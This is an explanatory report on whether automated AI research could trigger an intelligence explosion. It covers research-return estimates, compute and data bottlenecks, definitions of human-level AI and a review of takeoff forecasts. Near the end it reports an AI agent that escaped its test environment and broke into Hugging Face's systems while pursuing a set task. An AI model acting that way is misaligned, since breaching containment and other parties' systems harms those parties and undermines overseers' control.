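In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated a value of about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose improvement and the work behind it are unusually well recorded. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at AI research itself and measured effort by the number of people publishing in a field. Their central estimates for three subfields were between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes values below 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2.

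The most prominent paper to use these estimates is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in September. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper averages Ho and Whitfill's figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks. The same calculation makes software infinitely good less than two months later, so the formula must fail at some point.

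That timetable depends on λ − β as well as *r*, and the λ value of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although larger teams normally get less out of each member. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

Chan and colleagues list several other reasons to distrust the estimates:

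- Computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have needed the extra hardware, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of tools. Counting them would raise *r*.
- The estimates concern efficiency in training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on efficiency in use. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar.
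- Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year. It may not hold for research efforts that grow a thousandfold.

The model also treats a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs. A huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one genius can, so the model may underestimate the effect of gains in ability. Overall, the data favour an *r* slightly above 1 for a fully automated loop without bottlenecks, but they are too weak to rule out 0.7.

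### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the fullest sceptical argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks the claim of sustained acceleration is extraordinary and needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered. His main objections are that good ideas become harder to find, that some part of the process will hold back the rest, and that physical limits will eventually stop the acceleration. He also argues that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only steady improvement in what computers can do.

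He is right that ideas get harder to find. By 2014, according to Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, it took 18 times as much research effort to double the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. But eighteenfold growth is only about four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period, which makes *r* about 5. Labour alone would give a lower figure, because their measure of effort is based on total research spending, which includes equipment. Still, the returns to chip research stayed far above 1 even as it got much harder. Self-improvement would fizzle out only if ideas got harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

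The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also argue from diminishing returns. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. This is further evidence that β is above zero, which Chan and colleagues also assume. The rising cost is a serious obstacle as long as companies have to pay for more people and chips to keep up the pace. It matters less if better software supplies the extra labour, in which case the outcome again depends on whether λ exceeds β.

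CITP made an earlier argument related to Thorstad's about steady improvement. It suggested that designing machines might be like playing chess, where each increase in a program's playing strength requires a much larger increase in computing power. If the rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time *T* is roughly *T* log *T*, so it grows barely faster than linearly.

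Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a reason to be careful with such examples. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning against the same opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line improves exponentially when measured by those odds. Whether the gains look diminishing or explosive therefore depends on the choice of scale. The research model avoids this problem only for efficiency, by measuring software by the hardware it saves, which translates directly into a number of AI researchers. Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion of labour, and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

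### Experiments and the chips to run them

All the estimates above 1 assume that nothing else runs short, and computing power is the most likely to do so. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI models used an average of 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Expert-level AI with today's running costs would therefore give the company the equivalent of 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten either way, who would all have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips.

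How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Suppose the pace of research is

(½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is labour, both equal to 1 today. If ρ is negative, each needs the other. As labour becomes unlimited, the second term vanishes, and with *K* fixed the pace can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, which gives a maximum of about 30 times today's pace. The maximum would be only 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 2 at ρ = −1.

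A limit of 30 on the research speedup would prevent runaway growth in the mathematical sense, but it would still allow a decade of software progress in four months. A company would approach that limit slowly, though. At ρ = −0.2, a thousand times as much labour makes research only about ten times as fast.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for compute. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed with relative prices. If a company buys far more compute whenever it becomes cheaper relative to salaries, researchers and compute are good substitutes.

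Whitfill and Wu's results depended on what counts as an experiment. They found that labour and compute were substitutes when they treated all research compute alike, but complements, each of little use without the other, when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If the two are complements, software alone can't produce an explosion, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute an experiment needs but make the largest training runs more powerful by the same factor, and experiments have to grow along with those runs.

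Ho and Whitfill reach a similar result with a simpler calculation. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, then doubling labour alone increases the total by only 26%. This cuts *r* to a third of its value, lowering their range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. The same historical data can therefore put *r* above or below the threshold, depending on an assumption about compute that nobody has tested well.

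Small experiments might suffice, since scaling laws already let developers predict the loss of a large model from much smaller ones, and better researchers might find ways to learn more from small experiments. A company could settle the question by randomly assigning teams different amounts of compute and labour. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

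### Data, and the comparison with mathematics

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present pace. Developers already get around this limit in mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning, which works there because a computer can check the answers.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics that what worked for AI in mathematics can work there too. AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. He credits persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and thinks AI research also has plenty of undiscovered improvements that these strengths could find. He estimates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

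The comparison works best for tasks such as making a program run faster, where a score is available within minutes, and less well for choosing what to study. A proof that passes a computer check is correct, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out takes a great deal of compute. Research also speeds up by less than the increase in labour. Fifty times as much labour makes research about five times as fast in Forethought's formula with ρ = −0.2, and about nine times as fast in a formula that Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace varies as labour to the power 0.55.

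Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, argues the opposite in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. AI researchers have never written down much of what they know, such as how to judge a promising idea, coordinate dozens of projects or run a huge computing cluster. Even a system that learned very efficiently from data would have nothing to learn these skills from. Reed imagines recording every employee at the chipmaker TSMC as they work. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to use them would probably fail, and such delays could stretch a takeoff by several years.

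Davidson replies that people show how little data is necessary. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than self-driving cars have needed. An AI that found a similarly efficient way to learn in one field could apply it in others, and companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data. But Davidson assumes that automated researchers will find that method quickly, and Reed thinks inventing new approaches is what they will be worst at. AI's recent work in mathematics counts somewhat against Reed, since the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture needed a new construction, but it isn't evidence about skills that nobody knows how to score.

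### Work that AI can't speed up

The slowest part of a process can limit the whole. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of research instantly, while people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. Research becomes ten times as fast, and improving the AI further can't make it faster until AI takes over some of that 10%.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary spurt of growth. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. If AI makes the first process a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half. Progress accelerates while the first half is shrinking, and then almost stops. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of model. So the loop could be above its threshold for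 a year and then drop below it.

They also distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from those that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI could become superhuman at optimising code, and keep improving at it faster and faster, without getting much better at law or management. A self-sustaining loop in AI research is therefore compatible with fairly ordinary growth in everything else.

Some steps take time, and Fermi's reactor shows how much difference a delay can make. A little under 1% of the neutrons from uranium emerge seconds after the nucleus splits instead of immediately. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled in about a second instead of two minutes at the same *k* of 1.0006, making it much harder to control.

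Like reactor physicists, Ord uses the term "generation time", in his case for the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. If every generation takes at least a week, only finitely many can occur before any given date, so ability can't become infinite by then, however much each AI improves on the last. Ability can still grow faster than any exponential. For example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after looks like the start of a hyperbola, but if that pattern continues, ability never becomes infinite.

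*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a course that Ord considers plausible: growth accelerates as AI shortens each generation, becomes a very fast exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally flattens as software approaches a ceiling. Some self-improvement loops are already very short. An AI can rewrite the program that manages its tools in seconds, but such rewrites soon stop helping unless the model itself improves.

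The timetable from Chan and colleagues runs into this problem before it reaches its tenfold speed-up. By then software would be doubling every two weeks, but the largest training runs can take three months or more. Developers could train for less time or keep improving one model without starting again, but nobody knows how much that would help.

Software improvement must also have a limit, and Chan and colleagues accept that *r* will eventually fall below 1. A program that already uses its chips at half their top speed can become at most twice as fast. Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up requires software to become about 360 times better on the same hardware. The 700-fold gain since 2019 makes that seem possible, but developers achieved it while their computing power was growing rapidly.

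### How strong the loop is now

The value of *r* describes what would happen if AI did all the research, which it doesn't yet. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also applies while people are still involved. The acceleration is self-sustaining if doubling software raises AI's ability enough, and that ability produces enough additional research, to double software again in less time with no extra people or chips.

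They estimate each link in the chain:

1. Each doubling of software adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
2. Algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so each doubling of effort has gone with one doubling of software.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, 4.5 points must therefore at least double the productivity of research. That is about 15% per point.
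4. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived.

At 9%, one doubling of software leads to about 0.6 of another, which is the equivalent of *k*. Despite their concern, Chan and colleagues also say that AI hasn't reached the threshold.

The figure of 0.6 is very rough. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, as one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, and nothing else changes, the figure doubles to about 1.2 and the loop is already self-sustaining. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has achieved less than the calculation assumes, and the loop is weaker. In a July note published by METR (2026),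 two of the economists say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, though it could also soon fade.

Naam is much more sceptical. In an essay from September, he calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a current *k* of 0.1 to 0.2. He accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive and expects it to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he thinks a runaway would require a major conceptual breakthrough. Besides OpenAI's data on its agents, he cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none with full autonomy.

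Naam's essay came out two months before METR's report on Anthropic. His argument that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating no longer holds. His argument from diminishing returns isn't affected, because METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, not how quickly ideas were running out. The paper by Chan and colleagues and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues also predate the report and don't account for its findings.

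### Why a doubled pace doesn't settle it

The doubled pace METR found at Anthropic doesn't imply that *r* is above 1, or that the loop sustains itself, though many people took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion had begun.

A tool that made every researcher exactly twice as productive, but never got any better, would double the pace of progress once. The pace would then hold steady, or slow as ideas became harder to find. The threshold depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to the pace. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, makes a related distinction between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into its own production. Iron tools, for example, have helped people mine and work more iron for three thousand years without causing an explosion in iron production.

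By METR's estimate of the new pace, Anthropic's best models gained about 26 points on the company's own version of the ECI in the year to October 2026. To reach the threshold of 15% per point, research productivity would have had to grow about fortyfold that year. Anthropic's staff said that AI made them 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, and the whole gain came within that year, productivity grew by only 10% per point. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of research requires researchers to be only about 3.5 times as productive, which would be 5% per point. On this rough check, METR's finding is consistent with a loop that is getting stronger but remains below its threshold.

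It fits the alternatives too. The company's scale may not match Epoch's, and the 15% would fall to 10% if each doubling of effort produced one and a half doublings of software. The gain per point has also been rising, according to Cunningham and colleagues. It could rise sharply when AI takes over the last tasks that people still do, because those tasks will no longer slow down the rest.

Money could close part of the gap. The calculation keeps the number of chips fixed, but better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this strengthens the loop, so progress could keep accelerating even if software alone falls short. It would accelerate more slowly, since companies take years to build chip factories and data centres. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who think spending on compute, which is growing even faster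 than capability, explains Anthropic's progress. Such spending can explain fast progress but not easily the recent acceleration, because METR found that growth in training compute hadn't sped up.

Companies already have much of the data that would narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord would add the generation times for each stage of training. He warns that even then, measurements over a limited period can't prove that growth will run away or that it won't, because the returns could change later. He also thinks that people worried about the pace shouldn't take much comfort if the loop falls short of sustaining itself, because if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade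 of progress even if the speed-up never compounded.

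## What it means for machines to pass human level

Charts of an intelligence explosion usually have a horizontal line marked "human", which the AI curve crosses. It isn't obvious which humans the line represents. Bostrom's book used two levels, one where a machine roughly matches the human baseline in general intellectual ability and another where it matches the combined intellect of all humanity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote his description as an example of a more basic assumption, that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale.

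### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky drew the best-known version of that scale, which he explains in the essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He writes that in everyday life we think of intelligence as running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His scale places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and continues far to the right. He reasons that the two humans' brains have the same parts and differ only in small adjustments, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

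If the human range is that narrow, AI should cross it quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) uses the picture to warn against timelines that give AI as long to get from an average person to Einstein as from a mouse to a chimpanzee.

But similar designs can perform very differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives the example of runners, whose bodies are nearly identical in design, though the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Brains may also vary because harmful mutations keep appearing in every generation. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but improving the machine can still be hard. So the similarity between the village idiot's brain and Einstein's is weak evidence of how much work it takes to get an AI from one level to the other.

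### Years from beginner to champion

Games provide the longest record of AI crossing the human range. The table also includes ImageNet, a test in which people or programs identify what a photograph shows.

| Task | Lower human level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | 1952, good amateur | 1994 | 42 |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017 | over 30 |
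| ImageNet | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) compares the ratings of chess programs with those of human players. A program from 1957 had a rating of about 800, typical of a beginner, though the source for that number is weak. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but no program had a higher rating than the best human until 2006, when one reached 2,902. That was an average gain of 43 points a year since 1957. By 2020 the best program had gained another 656 points, or 47 a year. Chess programs therefore improved at about the same average rate before and after they passed the best human.

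*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017 as the end point because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player that May. AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft.

AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition, but the human levels there are less reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the untrained level at 81%, the median score of five people who were allowed five guesses per image. It puts the trained level at 94.9%, the score of the better of two people who had studied the categories. Nobody practises this task professionally. If thousands of people spent their lives on it, the best of them would probably score higher, and AI would have had a wider range to cross.

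Language models have moved through the range of human ability on technical tests in years instead of decades. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to score groups of people as if they were AI models. On technical and scientific benchmarks, the trend in leading models passed average people in December 2022, skilled people working outside their own field in February 2024, and PhD-level experts in May 2025. The lab projected that the trend would reach top performers, such as Fields Medal winners in mathematics, in October 2027. AI seems to have reached that level in mathematics about a year early, since by November 2026 it had settled problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

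On the lab's scale, top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average people. That looks more like Hofstadter's picture than Yudkowsky's, although most groups had only two to four scores. Because chimpanzees haven't taken the tests, the scale can't show how either gap compares with the one between chimpanzees and humans.

Even five years is slow compared with a takeoff of days to months. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, though he points out that it took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. His claim about the space above Einstein could still be right. The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the range, so crossing times from when humans did the research may be a poor guide if AI takes over that work.

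### One ladder or several

The lab got its orderly ranking by leaving out 8 of 38 benchmarks, most of them designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, average people ranked above PhD-level experts. This was partly due to missing data, because average people had mostly taken the easy tests and experts the hard ones. Most groups of experts moved back above average people once the lab filled in plausible scores for them.

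People and AI models find different things hard. Someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about an everyday scene, but AI models often do better on the chemistry. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) found that between 2023 and 2026 AI passed expert scores in graduate-level science, competition mathematics, software engineering and structured medical diagnosis. They also found that people kept decisive advantages in staying reliable on long tasks, solving genuinely new problems, knowing what they don't know, and learning from few examples.

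Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, conclude that "no single ladder" exists for humans and machines to climb. AI far exceeds us at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. They think people imagine a mind catching up with ours because these systems talk as we do. In The Technium, Kelly wrote that evolution doesn't provide a ladder of intelligence either, because every living species has been evolving for equally long.

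Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the vertical axis of the takeoff chart. They point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligences can be ranked. Ranking them requires deciding how much each kind of task counts, and different reasonable choices give different results. Suppose, with made-up scores, that a machine gets 95 for science and 20 for learning on the job, while a person gets 40 and 80. If the two count equally, the person leads 60 to 57.5. If science counts for 60% of the total, the machine leads 65 to 56. A change in the weights can therefore move the machine past "human level" even if its abilities stay the same.

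This argument doesn't imply that AI is unintelligent. On this view, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score proves whether a system has general intelligence. People also have odd gaps, such as very little working memory.

The best reply is that AI benchmarks largely agree with one another. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even for benchmarks in different subjects, the median was 0.68. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker factor mostly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at working as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

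Benchmark scores can share a common factor without one underlying ability causing it. Children with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age, and newer AI models are likewise better at most things. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one ability drives all the scores, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve them all because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI takes the second factor in the scores as slight evidence for the contingent world. Superhuman programming wouldn't automatically bring progress in anything else there.

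The common factor is good evidence that AI models can be ranked against each other, at least roughly, but much weaker evidence that people belong in the same ranking, since the lab's difficulties came from adding people. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, argues that AI could therefore become superhuman without ever being an ordinary human-level mind. If an AI has to match people at everything to count as human-level, it will be far ahead of them at most things by the time it qualifies.

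### Where different definitions put the line

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard, requiring AGI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a system that scores 100% qualifies as AGI.

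| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled in about two years, but the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. An AI with full marks for everything else would get 90% and still not be AGI. Marcus wrote the definition with people who expect superintelligence soon, so it at least gives both sides something to measure. The definition doesn't specify whether an AI may wait for instructions or has to act on its own, an important gap that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

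Adding up the scores also assumes that a strength can make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root. Within general knowledge, GPT-4 got full marks in four areas and zero for culture. Its ordinary average was 80%, but its geometric mean was 6%, and even that was above zero only because the paper replaced the zero score with a tiny positive number. The same method would reduce GPT-5's total of 57% substantially because of its missing memory.

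In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single line with a grid. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, the grid separates depth, or how well a system does a task, from breadth, or how many kinds of task it can do. The levels of depth run from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent", "expert" (better than 90% of skilled adults) and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A Go program can be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot is general but only emerging.

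Economic definitions of human-level AI are based on the work it can do for an employer. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart because the researchers were asked to predict different things.

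Whether a machine has passed human level also depends on the test. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, while AI's effect on the economy remained small.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has passed human level by some, but not all, of these standards. The Policy Lab's PhD-level experts match Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is weaker than GPT-5, and Fable 5.2 is 24 ECI points above GPT-5. Fable 5.2 is therefore well past the average expert on technical tests. But it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, so it isn't yet a substitute for people in most paid work. It would also fall short of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard if, like GPT-5, it can't store what it learns.

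For takeoff, the most relevant standard is whether AI can do AI research without people. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that people still choose the research goals. An AI could meet this standard and fail the others, because it could design a better successor without being able to follow a film or run a shop.

### "We are in the Singularity"

Several people building AI said in 2026 that machines had begun to pass human level. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Axios. In November, days after a mathematician at Anthropic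 announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he also warned of losing control over AI that improves itself.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up". Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined "singularity". He argues that technology isn't growing beyond human control, since people could still switch AI off. He adds that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people. He doesn't expect a singularity this decade.

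Marcus is right that the lack of a definition of "singularity" is a serious problem, especially as researchers at Hassabis's company have published one. Genewein and colleagues reserve the strict sense for hyperbolic growth, though they note that people now use the word for the result of any rapid takeoff. Nobody has shown that AI is growing hyperbolically, so the declarations are unsupported in the strict sense.

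In their article for the University of Sydney, Riemer and Peter use a looser definition, which they attribute to Vinge. It requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. They say today's AI does neither, and that it can't make itself smarter because developers freeze the network after training. A single model can't improve itself this way, but in Good's loop each machine designs the next, and part of that loop already exists. Whether machines exceed human intelligence depends on which of the definitions above one accepts.

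Altman seems to mean something milder. Fortune (2026) contrasts his view with Kurzweil's, in which machines overtake humanity in an unmistakable break and progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman thinks the change begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. He may be right, but almost any period of rapid progress would fit that description, which makes incidents like one in July hard to interpret. An AI agent running on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent was pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could still shut it down, although its escape sounds like a step towards the singularity.

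Bostrom has suggested that people might not notice when machines pass human level. In remarks to Business Insider quoted by The Week, he compares it to falling into a black hole. Someone who drifts past the event horizon can never return, yet everything around them looks the same as before. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement so far. He says AI can't learn continually, so using it is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

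If he is right, neither the unchanged feel of ordinary life nor Altman's sense of living through the singularity is evidence about whether Altman's claim is true. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's event horizon lies from its mass and spin. The nearest equivalent for AI is the point where the returns to research pass 1, and current estimates are too uncertain to show which side of it we are on.

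## How forecasts based on these curves have fared

The oldest dated forecasts of takeoff have already failed. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level machines by 2010, and about a decade later moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Most of the forecasts people still argue about are for dates that have not yet arrived, so only the steps leading up to them can be checked.

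### The long-range dates

Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, so his forecast has four years left. He described a failure in which hardware curves would level off early in the 2000s, and that didn't happen. This is consistent with his forecast but doesn't confirm it.

Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. In 2001 he also predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision. That is about 400 times less per dollar than he predicted, or about 50 times less with the lower-precision arithmetic that AI programs can often use. His forecast for human-level AI could still turn out right, because companies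 now train models in data centres that cost billions of dollars, so the computing power that $1,000 buys matters much less.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* extrapolated the compute available for training. She made five guesses at how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain, then worked out when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with predicting that effective compute would drive progress, but says her date, in the early 2050s, was about twenty years too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's help with research to the calculation, which moved the median to 2043. Updated for the growth in compute and the improvement in algorithms since then, his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

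Most of the forecast error came from the assumed growth rates. If the requirement is ten orders of magnitude away, developers reach it in 20 years when growth is half an order of magnitude a year, but in ten years when growth is one order of magnitude a year.

Aschenbrenner used much the same method in 2024 and found it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research from end to end, with people supervising. Aschenbrenner's forecast hasn't come true yet, but there is still a year left.

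| Forecast | What it extrapolated | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power, compared with the brain | Human level by 2010 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Mainly computer hardware | Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computing power per dollar | Human level by 2029, singularity by 2045 | Neither date has come |
| Cotra, 2020 | Effective compute | Early 2050s | Not yet due, but looks too late |
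| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Effective compute | AGI plausible by 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Task length and AI's help with research | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Not yet due; most measures somewhat behind |

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check than the others because it makes many numerical predictions for intermediate dates. Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario fits into 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to 75%.

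Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd also points out that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. Progress can run decades late but only a year or two early, so the median date is later than the most likely one.

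Through the summer of 2026, AI's contribution to research lagged further behind the scenario than most other measures. After METR reported on Anthropic, the authors concluded that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of that change must reflect better information, since METR dates the start of the acceleration to October 2025.

### How the AI Futures Project gets a date from a chart

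Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. Their newer model, from December 2025, works in three stages:

1. It extends METR's time-horizon trend to a level at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. This milestone is called the automated coder.
2. It estimates how quickly AI gains "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it can replace the whole research staff. This is the superhuman AI researcher.
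3. It then lets AI improve itself without people. Doublings get faster if research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

At every stage, the model adjusts for growth in compute and staff and for AI's help with research. It runs many simulations with different settings to get a range of dates. Some of the settings come from data, and the rest are the authors' guesses.

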